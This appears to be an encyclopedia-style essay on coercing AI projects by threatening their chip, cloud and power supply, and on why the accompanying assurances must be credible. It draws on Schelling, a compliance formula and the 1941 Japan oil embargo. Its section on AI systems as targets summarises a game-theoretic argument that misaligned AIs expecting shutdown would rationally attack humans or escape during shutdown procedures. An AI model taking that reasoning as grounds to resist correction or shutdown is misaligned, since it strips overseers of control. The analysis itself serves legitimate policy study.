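# Pairing threats to cut off AI computing supply with credible assurances

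## Threats, assurances and the supply of AI chips

Pairing a threat to cut off computing supply with a credible assurance is a strategy for restraining AI development. One party, the coercer, controls chips, cloud access, spare parts or electricity that an AI project needs. It threatens to stop or sharply reduce that supply if the project takes a specified action, and promises to leave the supply alone if the project refrains. The coercer may be a government, a coalition of governments or a company. The project may belong to a state or a private developer.

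The promise matters because a project that expects to lose its supply whatever it does gains nothing by holding back. Instead, it has a reason to race to reach a decisive capability, or independence from the supplier, before the cutoff takes effect. The economist Thomas Schelling set out this logic in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), written when nuclear strategy was the pressing subject. Political scientists now use the term "coercive assurance" for the promise he had in mind, that the threatened punishment will not come if the target complies.

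### What an AI project needs from others

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. For frontier systems, it comes mostly from AI accelerators, specialised chips that operators install by the thousand in data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce an international AI agreement, cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It equates a site drawing 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators.

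An accelerator depends on three things that are hard to get. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. High-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the die, feeds it data fast enough to keep it running. Advanced packaging joins the two on one base, and the leading process is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Very few firms can supply any of the three, and a single company makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

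| Stage | Who holds it | What a cutoff there takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Finished accelerators |
| Fabrication of logic dies | TSMC of Taiwan, for almost all advanced dies | New accelerators of any design |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | The same |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | The same |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML of the Netherlands | The means to build a rival chip factory |
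| Cloud | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others | The use of chips that someone else owns |
| Power | Utilities, grid operators, data-centre owners | The use of chips already installed |

Some of these narrow points serve AI almost exclusively, while others serve the whole electronics industry. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the four big AI chip designers took over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic dies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* gives a lower packaging share, roughly 80 to 85 per cent, after TSMC expanded its capacity during 2025 and memory became the bottleneck. On either figure, a coercer that wants to hit AI and little else would do better to restrict packaging, memory or finished accelerators than advanced fabrication in general. Epoch AI's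 *AI chip components* reports that supply of all three inputs has been tight since 2023, so replacements would also be hard to find.

Companies that design their own AI chips still depend on outside suppliers for manufacturing and memory. Google designs its accelerators with help from Broadcom, and Amazon works with partners such as Marvell and Alchip, but Epoch AI counts both Google and Amazon among the buyers of TSMC's wafers and packaging and of high-bandwidth memory.

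A developer without chips of its own depends on even more people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a share prospectus in October 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure and, through them, on chip manufacturing in Taiwan. Anthropic also warned investors that the big cloud providers sell competing models and might favour those when allocating capacity, and that politics could affect its access to electricity and water. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Its customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Even a short or partial cutoff could therefore hurt such a company well beyond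 its research, because it would have less capacity to sell while many of its costs stayed fixed.

An embargo on new AI chips slows a project's growth, but the project can keep using the chips it already has. To cut off installed chips, a coercer needs control of the cloud account, the building or the power line. Koopmanschap and Barten note that where chips sit together in a monitored facility, the operator can cut power to all of them from a single point. They also think that, in the worst case, governments could halt the production of new AI chips, because only a handful of factories, memory makers and machine suppliers exist. They assess only technical feasibility, and expressly leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty issues, which are many of the problems a real coercer would face.

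### Schelling's two kinds of threat

Schelling's examples come mostly from war, but one is a supply cutoff. In June 1945, French forces under Charles de Gaulle occupied the Aosta Valley, a province of northern Italy, against Allied plans, and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. Expelling them by force would have split the alliance, and argument had failed. President Truman then told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more supplies until it withdrew. The army depended entirely on American supplies, and by Schelling's account the threat worked. He thought the method was safe as well as effective because a supply cutoff does little harm on the first day and not much more on the second. It involves no sudden blow that would provoke a violent response, and it leaves the next decision to the other side.

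Truman wanted the French to undo something they had done. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats of this kind, which aim to make an adversary act or stop what it is already doing. Deterrence, the more familiar kind, aims to keep an adversary from starting. A deterrer can prepare the threat and wait, perhaps forever, punishing only if the adversary takes the forbidden action. Compellence usually requires the coercer to begin the punishment and continue it until the adversary acts, because beginning it is often the only way to show commitment.

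Both kinds of threat need an assurance. Schelling gives the example of a man with a gun who says, "One more step and I shoot." He argued that this deters only if the other man also hears the unspoken "And if you stop I won't." The object of a threat is to give somebody a choice, and a man who expects to be shot either way has none. Schelling allowed one exception, which is that the threat works without an assurance if stopping keeps the man out of range. A supplier can still cut off an AI project that complies, so the exception does not apply.

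Deterrence mostly needs no separate assurance. A gunman who threatens to shoot a man if he moves also promises not to shoot if he stays where he is, and each day that the man stays and nobody shoots confirms that promise. The forbidden act is usually clear too, since a tripwire marks the ground it protects.

Compellence has neither advantage. In Schelling's example of a demand to move back a mile, the adversary has to believe that moving will not be followed by shooting or by a demand for a second mile. Nothing in the present situation can show him that, and the only evidence Schelling could suggest was a long record of keeping one's word. "Go back" also leaves the distance unclear, unlike "stop where you are". Once begun, a coercive campaign is disruptive and tempts the coercer to change its aims partway through, and an attentive target will expect this.

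A compellent demand also needs a deadline, or the target can put off complying indefinitely, but a deadline that is too short makes compliance impossible. The coercer must be able to stop or reverse the pressure when the target gives in. Truman could meet these conditions fairly easily. He demanded that troops leave a specific valley, which they could do quickly and in plain view, and by using the word "until" he told de Gaulle how to get his supplies back.

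Even so, compellence often fails. Biddle's *Coercion Theory*, an introduction to Schelling's ideas for military readers, cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time. The cases studied involve states and mostly military pressure, so the figure is at best a rough guide to what a chip cutoff could achieve.

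Whether a threat to cut off AI chips is deterrence or compellence depends on what the project is doing when the threat arrives. "If you begin a training run above this size, deliveries stop" is deterrence. "Deliveries have stopped, and will resume when you shut down the run" is compellence, and so is a demand to hand over or delete a finished model. Schelling pointed out that a threat meant to stop an ongoing activity is much like compellence, even if the coercer calls it deterrence. Frontier developers train and deploy more or less continuously, so a coercer that waits until a project alarms it will probably have to compel rather than deter. This is a fairly strong argument for announcing the red line, the act that triggers the cutoff, before anyone is near it.

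Schelling also saw that a threat can backfire if it comes without an assurance. In his example of surprise attack, an enemy who believes that an attack is coming anyway has more reason to do what the threat was meant to prevent, and to do it sooner. An AI project that believes its chip supply will be cut off anyway has the same reason to race.

### What a coercive assurance does not promise

The word "assurance" covers several different promises, which people often confuse. *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* (Pauly, 2025) separates them by what each one pledges.

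Reassuring an adversary means telling it "I mean you no harm." Governments do this to calm a rival that has mistaken defensive preparations for aggressive ones. A coercer cannot honestly say this, because it does mean harm under certain conditions and needs the target to know that. Coercive assurance is narrower and promises only "if you comply, I will not harm you." The target can believe this while still regarding the coercer as an enemy. For example, a government could openly wish that a foreign AI project did not exist and still keep a promise to let the project buy chips while it stays below an agreed limit.

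Reassuring an ally commits the speaker to defend it, whereas a coercive assurance commits the speaker only to withhold a punishment. A promise to protect a complying AI project from its competitors would be the first kind of commitment, and would be much harder for the coercer to keep.

A reward, which Pauly calls an inducement, is a benefit on top of relief from punishment. In 2019 the Trump administration offered North Korea both if it gave up its nuclear weapons. Washington would lift some sanctions, which would end a punishment, and the country would also receive aid and investment as a reward. With chips the two are harder to tell apart, because the distinction depends on what level of supply counts as normal. Resuming deliveries that the coercer stopped last month fulfils an assurance, and supplying twice as many chips as before is a reward. But a developer that has bought chips freely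 for years will regard continued sales as normal, while a government that licenses each shipment may regard the same sales as a favour. If the two sides never settle this, the coercer may believe it has been generous while the target believes it has been punished.

Rewards can still support an assurance. Pauly cites an American offer in August 2013 to let Iran keep a limited capacity to enrich uranium, which helped speed up the secret talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement. Such an offer is some evidence that the coercer wants a deal and has not already decided to punish.

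Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that power makes a state's threats more believable but makes the accompanying promises of restraint less so. Pauly calls this tension the assurance dilemma.

### Coercion and denial

A supplier can also withhold chips to keep a project weak. Whether this denial succeeds does not depend on what the target decides. Schelling described the underlying contrast, between brute force and coercion, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book. Brute force has to overcome the enemy's strength, while coercion works on his wants and fears and requires that he be able to avoid the pain by giving way.

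His example of a jail applies well here. A jail meant to keep criminals off the streets succeeds by locking up many of them, while one meant to frighten people out of crime succeeds when it has to lock up few. Similarly, a policy of denial succeeds when the target ends up with little compute, but a coercive threat succeeds best when the coercer never has to carry it out and the target keeps buying chips while observing the limit.

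A permanent ban on chip sales is therefore denial, however severe or public it is. The ban sets no condition, so it contains no assurance, and nothing the target does will bring the chips back. Such a ban may be good policy for a government that has given up on changing the target's mind. But it gives the target no reason to stop because, in Biddle's summary of the theory, a target that suffers whether or not it concedes will not concede.

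It is often hard to tell from outside whether a real restriction is coercion or brute force. Schelling remarked that the difference lies as often in the intent as in the instrument, and the target cannot observe intent. Pauly makes a similar point about economic sanctions. Coercers generally hold force in reserve, but sanctions are often already in place, so the target has to guess whether the coercer ever meant to lift them. American controls on chip sales to China can be read as either coercion or brute force.

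The word "denial" can mislead here because it has two senses. Strategists use the term "deterrence by denial", which Biddle describes as persuading an adversary that his attack would fail. This is a form of coercion because it works through the adversary's decision. Denial can also mean withholding chips to keep a project weak, which does not depend on any decision by the project.

### Who can threaten whom

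The obvious case is a state coercing an AI project in another state. The coercer can stop exports of chips and chipmaking machines and bar the target from its companies' cloud services. It has no authority over data centres and power stations abroad, so its leverage is mainly over the growth of the target's computing capacity. The coercer is also likely to be a rival that would gain from the target's weakness, so the target will naturally suspect that it intends to cut off supply even if the target complies.

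A coalition can do more against a leading project than one country can, because the chokepoints in the chip supply chain are spread across several countries. TSMC is in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, two of the three memory makers in South Korea, and Nvidia and the largest cloud companies in the United States. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include export controls on AI chips and one would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement. In the control regime they describe, officials would deny chip transfers to outsiders by default. This exclusion is coercion if any state can end it by joining and accepting inspection, and denial if membership is closed. A coalition's promise to restore supply also depends on every essential supplier, since any one of them could keep the target short of chips by continuing to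 refuse to sell.

A government has the most direct means of pressure over a company on its own territory. It can act on the building and the power supply as well as on future chips, and it can issue orders. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) quotes Jan Karstens, a software executive, who recalls that Anthropic received an order in the summer of 2026 to block foreign nationals from its top models. He says the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone. The order concerned access to the models and did not affect Anthropic's compute, but it is a fair indication of how quickly and bluntly domestic pressure can take effect.

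Companies can make such threats too. A cloud provider that hosts a developer and competes with it could threaten to withdraw capacity, and the developer would have to consider whether any concession would satisfy a provider that also wants its customers.

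## How a threatened project chooses between complying and racing

According to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, a rational target of a threat weighs how likely the coercer is to punish it for resisting and how likely the coercer is to leave it alone if it complies. When the threat is to an AI project's supply, the project also weighs how likely it is to get what it needs before the supply runs out. A short formula combines these three probabilities.

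### The target's calculation

The formula has five quantities, all as the project itself estimates them:

- p is the chance of a cutoff if the project goes ahead with the forbidden act.
- w is the chance that it gets what it needs before the cutoff takes effect. That could be a finished model or a supply of its own, and either way the cutoff no longer hurts.
- q is the chance of a cutoff even though the project complied.
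- L is the loss from a cutoff.
- v is the gain from going ahead.

Going ahead is worth v − p(1−w)L. Complying is worth −qL, since a project that has stopped gains nothing and still runs some risk of a cutoff. So the project complies if

p(1−w)L − qL > v.

The left side is the punishment the project can expect to avoid by complying. A project that goes ahead will also hurry, because speed raises w, so in practice the alternative to complying is racing.

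Set L at 100, v at 20 and w at 0.3. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real project.

| Situation | p | q | Loss to a complier | Left side | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable threat and believable promise | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 | 63 − 10 = 53 | Complies |
| Harsher threat, weaker promise | 1 | 0.6 | 100 | 70 − 60 = 10 | Races |
| Doubtful promise, complier keeps its stockpile | 0.9 | 0.3 | 100 | 63 − 30 = 33 | Complies |
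| Doubtful promise, complier gives up its stockpile | 0.9 | 0.3 | 150 | 63 − 45 = 18 | Races |
| Cutoff equally likely either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 100 | 63 − 90 = −27 | Races |

With a believable threat and a believable promise, the project complies by a wide margin. Suppose the coercer then tries to look tougher by cutting off a neighbouring project without warning. The threat becomes certain, but the project also concludes that good behaviour offers little protection, and q rises to 0.6. The extra certainty adds 7 points to the left side and the lost trust removes 50, so the left side drops to 10 and the project races.

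Even equal changes in p and q do not cancel out. Raising p by 0.1 adds 7 to the left side, while raising q by 0.1 subtracts 10, because a project that goes ahead has some chance of escaping the cutoff and one that has stopped does not. The larger w is, the more the coercer loses when p and q rise by the same amount.

A more painful cutoff helps only if the promise is fairly good. With p at 1 and q at 0.6, the project would comply only if the loss exceeded 200. If q rose to 0.7, q would equal p(1−w), and no loss would be large enough to make the project comply.

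If complying means handing over its reserve chips, a project loses more from a later cutoff, 150 instead of 100 in this example. A project that keeps its reserve will comply if q, the chance of being cut off anyway, is below 0.43, but one that must give up its reserve will comply only if q is below about 0.29. A coercer that demands the reserve therefore has to make a much more convincing promise not to cut the project off after it complies.

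When a cutoff is equally likely whether the project complies or races, the left side is negative, so the project would race even if the forbidden work were valuable to it only as a way out. McCallion (2025), in *Grand strategy*, describes such a move as a desperate grab for the gun. Germany's decision in early 1917 to renew submarine warfare against American ships may be an example. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* cites a case study by the political scientist Scott Wolford, who argues that German leaders had come to see American entry into the First World War as largely inevitable. If so, they no longer gained anything from restraint at sea.

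### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats v as a prize that the project collects whether or not a cutoff follows, but many AI projects would gain only if they finished the work. If the project collects its 20 only if it escapes the cutoff, its expected gain under the harsher threat falls to 6, and a left side of 10 is enough to make it comply. The project that gives up its stockpile would comply too. The project that faces a cutoff either way would still race, because its left side is below zero. But a project that believed it was close to a decisive advantage would put v far above 20. The result therefore depends heavily on what the project thinks it is about to achieve, which an outsider can hardly observe.

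Real projects also have more than two choices. They can stall, comply in part, or stop in public and carry on in secret. A project can keep the agreed limit while quietly building up a reserve, which reduces the damage from a broken promise. Its founders, investors and home government may also hold different views of q, but the formula includes only one.

Some of the harm from racing falls on others, so the project may ignore it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. A project trying to beat a cutoff date would have a similar reason to skip tests. A project that complies may also fall behind its rivals, even if its computing supply is never cut off.

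### What sets the chance of escape

An AI project's w depends on how much compute it already has, how much it can get elsewhere, and how much work remains. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Most of the hardware and software developments he lists would raise a project's w.

Barnett warns that states expecting a ban may stockpile compute so that they still have unmonitored capacity when it takes effect. A coercer that announces its threat long before it can act therefore gives the target time to prepare. Smuggled chips leave few formal records, and states may refuse to let anybody count the chips in military data centres, so the coercer may not know how large w is. A project with a hidden reserve must choose between revealing it, which might discourage a cutoff, and keeping it secret to protect it.

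Installed chips keep running under an export ban, so a project that finishes its model before the ban takes effect can go on using it with a small fraction of its hardware. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, while a cluster of a few can run it. Even if the project deletes the model, nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone.

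Better algorithms can substitute for missing chips. Barnett gives estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a training run that takes 90,000 chips today would take 30,000 in a year and 10,000 a year after that. At the high end, it would take 1,500 after one year. Because this range is so wide, any forecast of w is very uncertain. Distributed training, which spreads one run across separate clusters, could also let a project use many small sites that nobody monitors. A new domestic chip industry would develop more slowly, since new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature.

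How much the remaining work matters depends on the kind of cutoff. A project that needs three more months on chips it already owns has a w close to 1 against an export ban, because it needs no deliveries to finish. Its w is close to 0 if its electricity can be cut the same day, unless it has generators or a second site.

### Why fading leverage tempts a coercer to act early

Most of these influences raise w over time. With the earlier believable threat and promise, where p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the left side is 53 at w = 0.3, 35 at w = 0.5, and 17 at w = 0.7. The project gains 20 by going ahead, so the threat stops working when w passes two-thirds.

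Suppose the coercer expects to lose its leverage over the project next spring. Cutting off the computing supply now would still do the project serious harm, so even a coercer that sincerely wants a deal has a reason to do so before then.

The project can make the same calculation. It sees that the coercer has a motive to cut supply soon, so it raises its estimate of q. Once q passes 0.43, the project stops complying, even though w is still only 0.3 and the coercer has not broken any promise. The coercer may then see the project hurrying and take that as proof that it had to act. This can happen even if neither side misjudges the other.

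Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon described it in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell built a more general theory around it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Both start from the observation that war is wasteful, so there should always be some bargain that both sides prefer to fighting. But a side that expects to grow stronger cannot bind itself to respect the bargain later.

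*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives a bargaining example in which two sides dispute 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 20 of them, and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 from fighting. Both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40. The example can be extended by letting one side's chance of winning rise to 90 per cent next year. That side could then expect 72 from a war and would accept no less, leaving the other with at most 28. The weaker side can expect 40 by fighting today, so it has reason to fight now if next year's division will last, even though an enforceable promise to keep dividing the resources equally would suit both.

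With AI supply, power can shift in either direction. If w rises, the project becomes less dependent and cannot easily promise to respect the limit once the coercer has lost its leverage. But the coercer grows stronger if complying means surrendering chips or exposing every data centre, and it then cannot easily promise not to demand more. Fearon discussed a similar problem with strategic territory, where conceding strengthens the other side in the next dispute. A badly designed demand could therefore create a commitment problem where none existed. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* treats such cases as an extreme form of a wider problem, since a target may doubt a powerful coercer's promise even when the deal would leave the balance of power unchanged.

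Uncertainty strengthens the temptation. Barnett argues that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. He advises governments to act early rather than wait for clearer signals. That is sensible for a government that wants to keep its options open, but a developer who reads this advice learns that governments have good reason to move before there is proof of danger, and may raise q accordingly. In his contribution to Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that fear of a rival nearing a decisive capability can lead to preventive action even if the fear is mistaken.

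Barnett's proposals are milder than a cutoff. He wants governments to track existing chips, keep the supply chain concentrated and develop ways of monitoring data centres. If such measures slow the growth of w, they also weaken the coercer's motive to strike early, which should make its promise easier to believe. But they could make a suspicious project trust the promise less, because the coercer could use a register of every chip to choose what to switch off. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the coercer states its condition before it starts counting chips.

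### Japan in 1941

Japan's war against the United States is the best-known case of a desperate attack following a supply cutoff. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought roughly four-fifths of its oil from American suppliers. In July 1941 its troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. On 26 July President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, and the British and Dutch followed. American naval planners had warned him that month that an oil embargo would probably lead to an early attack on Malaya and the Indies.

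The terms of the freeze still allowed some trade in oil. Japanese buyers could apply for licences to buy lower-grade products, but the officials in charge of the frozen accounts released no dollars to pay for them, so the oil stopped from August.

Estimates put Japan's oil stockpile at very roughly 40 to 50 million barrels. Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval general staff, told Emperor Hirohito at the end of July 1941 that it would last about two years, or a year and a half if war came. In October he complained that the navy was burning 400 tons of oil an hour and pressed for a quick decision. Japanese planners also reckoned that if Japan waited, its fleet would fall from about 70 per cent of American naval strength in late 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944, as new American ships entered service.

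The two governments negotiated through the autumn. In November Japan offered to pull its troops out of southern Indochina if the United States restored trade and supplied oil. American officials drafted a reply that would have given Japan a limited amount of oil for civilian use during a three-month truce, but Secretary of State Cordell Hull dropped it after China objected strongly. On 26 November he handed the Japanese envoys much broader terms. Japan was to withdraw all its forces from China and Indochina and support no Chinese government except Chiang Kai-shek's. Another clause would in effect have nullified its alliance with Germany and Italy. In return, the United States would unfreeze Japanese assets and negotiate a trade agreement.

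Hull did offer an assurance, but it was weak. He marked the document tentative and without commitment, and it did not say whether "China" included Manchuria, which Japan had occupied a decade earlier. It also came very late. Japan's leaders had decided on 5 November to fight in early December if the talks failed, and the carriers bound for Hawaii left port at almost the same time as Hull delivered his terms.

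Japan's leaders expected that complying would weaken the country further and then bring more demands. Tojo Hideki, the army minister who became prime minister in October, argued that giving in over China would endanger Manchuria and even Japan's hold on Korea. In early September Nagano cited the siege of Osaka Castle, whose defenders accepted a peace in the winter of 1614 that lost them their moats. The attackers returned the following summer and took the castle. Nagano's fear corresponds to the greater loss a complier faces after giving up its stockpile. Japan would have left China, used up much of its oil, and then faced a larger American navy that could cut off the oil again.

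In the formula, p was already 1 because the punishment had begun. The chance of escape, w, was Japan's chance of capturing the Dutch wells and shipping the oil home before its stocks ran out. That chance fell each month, which gave Japan its own reason to act early.

Historians disagree about how the coercion failed. Scott Sagan, in *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988), describes a long and painful debate in which Japan's leaders weighed two options they found repugnant. He rejects the view that they rushed into national suicide. If he is right, a target can calculate fairly carefully and still choose a war it doubts it can win.

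In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Dale Copeland emphasises expectations about trade. He argues that Japan's leaders turned to war as they lost hope of regaining access to oil and other materials. He also links Roosevelt's hard line to the fate of the Soviet Union, since a Japan with secure supplies might have attacked Siberia while Germany advanced from the west. On this account, the United States had an aim that Japan could not have satisfied by complying in China.

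Edward Miller, a former corporate finance executive, emphasises money more than oil, arguing in *Bankrupting the Enemy* (2007) that the dollar freeze was the decisive weapon. In his account, Roosevelt meant the freeze as a temporary measure to bring Japan to reason, but State Department officials under Dean Acheson used their control over the dollars to make it total. If that is correct, the president may have intended a milder policy than the one Japan faced, but Tokyo could judge the policy only by the tankers that did not sail.

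None of these accounts shows that a better assurance would have prevented war. Japan valued its position in China so highly that it might have refused even a perfect promise. With p at 1, q at 0 and w at 0.3, the left side of the formula reaches only 70, and a government with v above 70 would still have gone ahead. The case better supports the narrower claim that a cutoff already in force, combined with broad demands and doubt that complying would restore supply, gave Japan a reason to use its reserves while it still had them.

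### When the target is an AI system

Threats could also target AI systems themselves. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, consider future AI systems that plan strategically, have roughly human-level abilities and pursue goals that their owners do not share. Such a system would have reason to expect shutdown whatever it did. Its owner may lawfully delete or retrain it, would profit from replacing it with a more obedient one, and could count on the state for help if it resisted.

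Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. A human attack means shutting down, retraining or totally controlling the AIs, and an AI attack means anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
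| AIs attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

The AIs do better by attacking whether humans attack them (1000 rather than 0) or leave them alone (5000 rather than 3000). The same is true for humans, so both sides attack and get 1000 each, when they could have had 3000 each by leaving one another alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game.

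A legal penalty for bad behaviour gives the AIs no reason to hold back here, because they already expect the worst. In the earlier formula, q is about as high as p, and the left side is at most zero.

Salib and Goldstein model a promise not to delete or reprogram AIs as a transfer. Humans still make the AIs work for them but treat them less badly, so that an AI that obeys gets 1500 and humans get 3500. The AIs then do better by obeying than by attacking, and humans still prefer this to leaving the AIs alone. But the result is fragile, because no transfer works if the payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent falls from 5000 to 3999. The AIs need more than 1000 to obey, which leaves humans with less than 2999, and humans would rather take the 3000 they get by ignoring the AIs.

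The promise is also hard to believe. Every improvement in the AIs' treatment requires humans to give something up, so humans would be tempted to reverse it. If AIs are growing more powerful, humans have a reason to attack while they can, and the AIs know it. Salib and Goldstein cite Fearon for this point, and a supplier with fading leverage has the same problem.

One proposed solution is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy one another would be unenforceable, because no court would survive a breach. But a court could enforce a small trade, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for some computing time. In the model, each trade gives both sides a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each side's total payoff exceeds the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack.

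That figure assumes that both sides value a distant trade as much as an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would in general only increase the number of trades required. With their payoffs, this holds only if the discount is tiny. If each trade has more than a 0.06 per cent chance of being the last, the expected total from trading stays below 5000, and a surprise attack on a peaceful partner yields more. The payoffs are schematic, so the exact percentage means little, but an AI that expects imminent shutdown has little reason to care about its thousandth trade. Salib and Goldstein also concede that mutual attack remains a possible outcome after AIs gain these rights, since neither side wants to be the only one that cooperates, and that trade would not restrain an AI powerful enough to win with almost no losses.

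*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that a shutdown protocol could be at least as safe and feasible under a regime of AI rights as under one that treats AIs as objects. This answers the objection to proposals of this kind that rights for AIs would outlaw the off-switch humans need if a system turns dangerous. The paper draws on due process, the legal principle that a person is entitled to fair procedures before the state acts against them. A fair procedure could keep the threat of shutdown against dangerous conduct (a high p in the formula) while making shutdown less likely for a system that behaves (a low q). But the procedure would take time, which a dangerous system could use to escape.

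## Why powerful coercers are disbelieved when they promise restraint

The United States, with its chip designers and cloud companies, is the country most likely to threaten an AI project's computing supply, but American threats usually fail. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, cites three counts that put their success rate at 18, 29 and 31 per cent. He also cites a count of threats by many countries, in which the side that spent more on its military got its way only 36 per cent of the time.

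Pauly argues that many targets of coercion believed the threats against them and refused because they expected to suffer even if they complied. The usual explanation for such refusals is that the targets thought the threat was a bluff or the pain was bearable. American leaders say little to assure targets that compliance will spare them. The National Security Strategy documents that the White House has published since 1987 contain, by Pauly's count, an average of thirteen times as many threats as coercive assurances.

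### How a stronger threat weakens the promise

Suppose a government demands that an AI project stop a training run, and the project doubts that the government would cut off its chips. To make the threat believable, the government gets a law passed that bans sales to the project and persuades its allies to join in. The project now believes the threat. But the law and the allies' bans will still be in place after the project stops its run, and the government may be unable to lift either. The project therefore trusts the government's promise of restraint less than before, and refuses to stop. If the government takes the refusal as a sign that its threat was too weak, it will add pressure and make the problem worse.

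This is how the assurance dilemma makes coercion fail even when the coercer would have kept its word. Pauly says the trade-off between credible threats and credible assurances can be gradual, as when a coercer grows stronger, or sudden, as when it gives up control of the punishment to seem committed. In 2017, for example, Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions imposed on Russia for interfering in the 2016 American election. This made the sanctions more certain to last but made it harder for a president to offer Moscow relief.

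Pauly looks for steps that make the promise of restraint easier to believe without weakening the threat. Weakening the threat would be a poor solution, because a project that expects no punishment has no reason to stop. He identifies three reasons why a target may expect punishment even after complying, and proposes a remedy for each.

### One punishment for several demands

Coercers often want several things from the same target. If the same punishment backs every demand, a target that meets only one of them is still punished. Schelling noticed this at home, where the threat of his anger stopped working on one child once another pointed out that "Daddy's mad already".

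In the 1970s and 1980s, other governments wanted South Africa to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and to end apartheid. Its leaders concluded that even if they signed, the economic pressure would continue because of apartheid. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues in the mid-1980s, but Congress overrode the president's veto and imposed comprehensive sanctions. South Africa stayed outside the treaty and secretly built a small nuclear arsenal. Pauly attributes its later decision to dismantle the weapons mainly to domestic politics, especially the white government's unwillingness to leave them to a Black-majority government.

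Licences to export AI chips could create the same problem. A government might want a foreign project to limit its training runs and cut its ties with the military. If the government refuses every licence until the project has done both, the project gets no licences for limiting its training runs alone.

Pauly's remedy is to separate the demands, so that each has its own punishment and a partial concession brings partial relief. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the project would lose 20 by limiting its training runs and 100 by losing all its chips. The table shows the project's total loss from each choice, first when one cutoff backs both demands and then when each demand is backed by a threat to cut half the chip supply.

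| Cost of cutting military ties | Punishment | Refuse both | Limit training only | Meet both | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | One cutoff | 100 | 120 | 110 | Refuses both |
| 90 | Split in half | 100 | 70 | 110 | Limits training |
| 60 | One cutoff | 100 | 120 | 80 | Meets both |
| 60 | Split in half | 100 | 70 | 80 | Limits training |

Splitting the punishment wins the coercer an extra concession when the military ties are worth 90 to the project, but loses it a concession it would otherwise have won when they are worth only 60. A coercer should therefore separate its demands if it cares mostly about the training limit or doubts that it could win both.

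The coercer would do better to divide the supply by quantity, or to treat cloud access and chip deliveries separately, than to trade logic dies for one concession and high-bandwidth memory for another. An accelerator needs both components, so releasing one without the other is not useful.

### Several parties that can each cut supply

A target may trust the government it is negotiating with and still fear that government's allies. In 1757 a French general accepted the surrender of the British garrison at Fort William Henry, in what is now New York State, and agreed to let it retreat. France's Native American allies had travelled hundreds of miles to fight for plunder and felt cheated of it. Some attacked the retreating column. The general seems to have meant his promise, but he had lost control of his allies.

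Pauly calls a coalition member a "spoiler" if it wants more from the target than the coercer has demanded, and a "partner" if it would settle for less. A spoiler may punish the target even after it has met the coercer's terms. In ordinary trade sanctions, a partner that resumes trade can make up for some of the damage when another country breaks the deal.

Partners are less useful with AI chips, because any one essential supplier can keep a project short of chips. One supplier can replace another only within the same stage of production. If Micron refuses to sell memory, for example, SK Hynix or Samsung could in principle provide it.

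Even a small risk from each party adds up. Suppose the American licensing agency, Congress, the governments of Taiwan and South Korea, and the chip designer could each stop deliveries. If each independently has a 95 per cent chance of honouring the deal, the chance that all five do is 77 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it falls to 59 per cent. The project would then face a 41 per cent chance of being cut off after complying, close to the level at which it stops complying in the earlier formula. The allies would probably follow Washington much of the time, which would make the risk smaller than calculated here.

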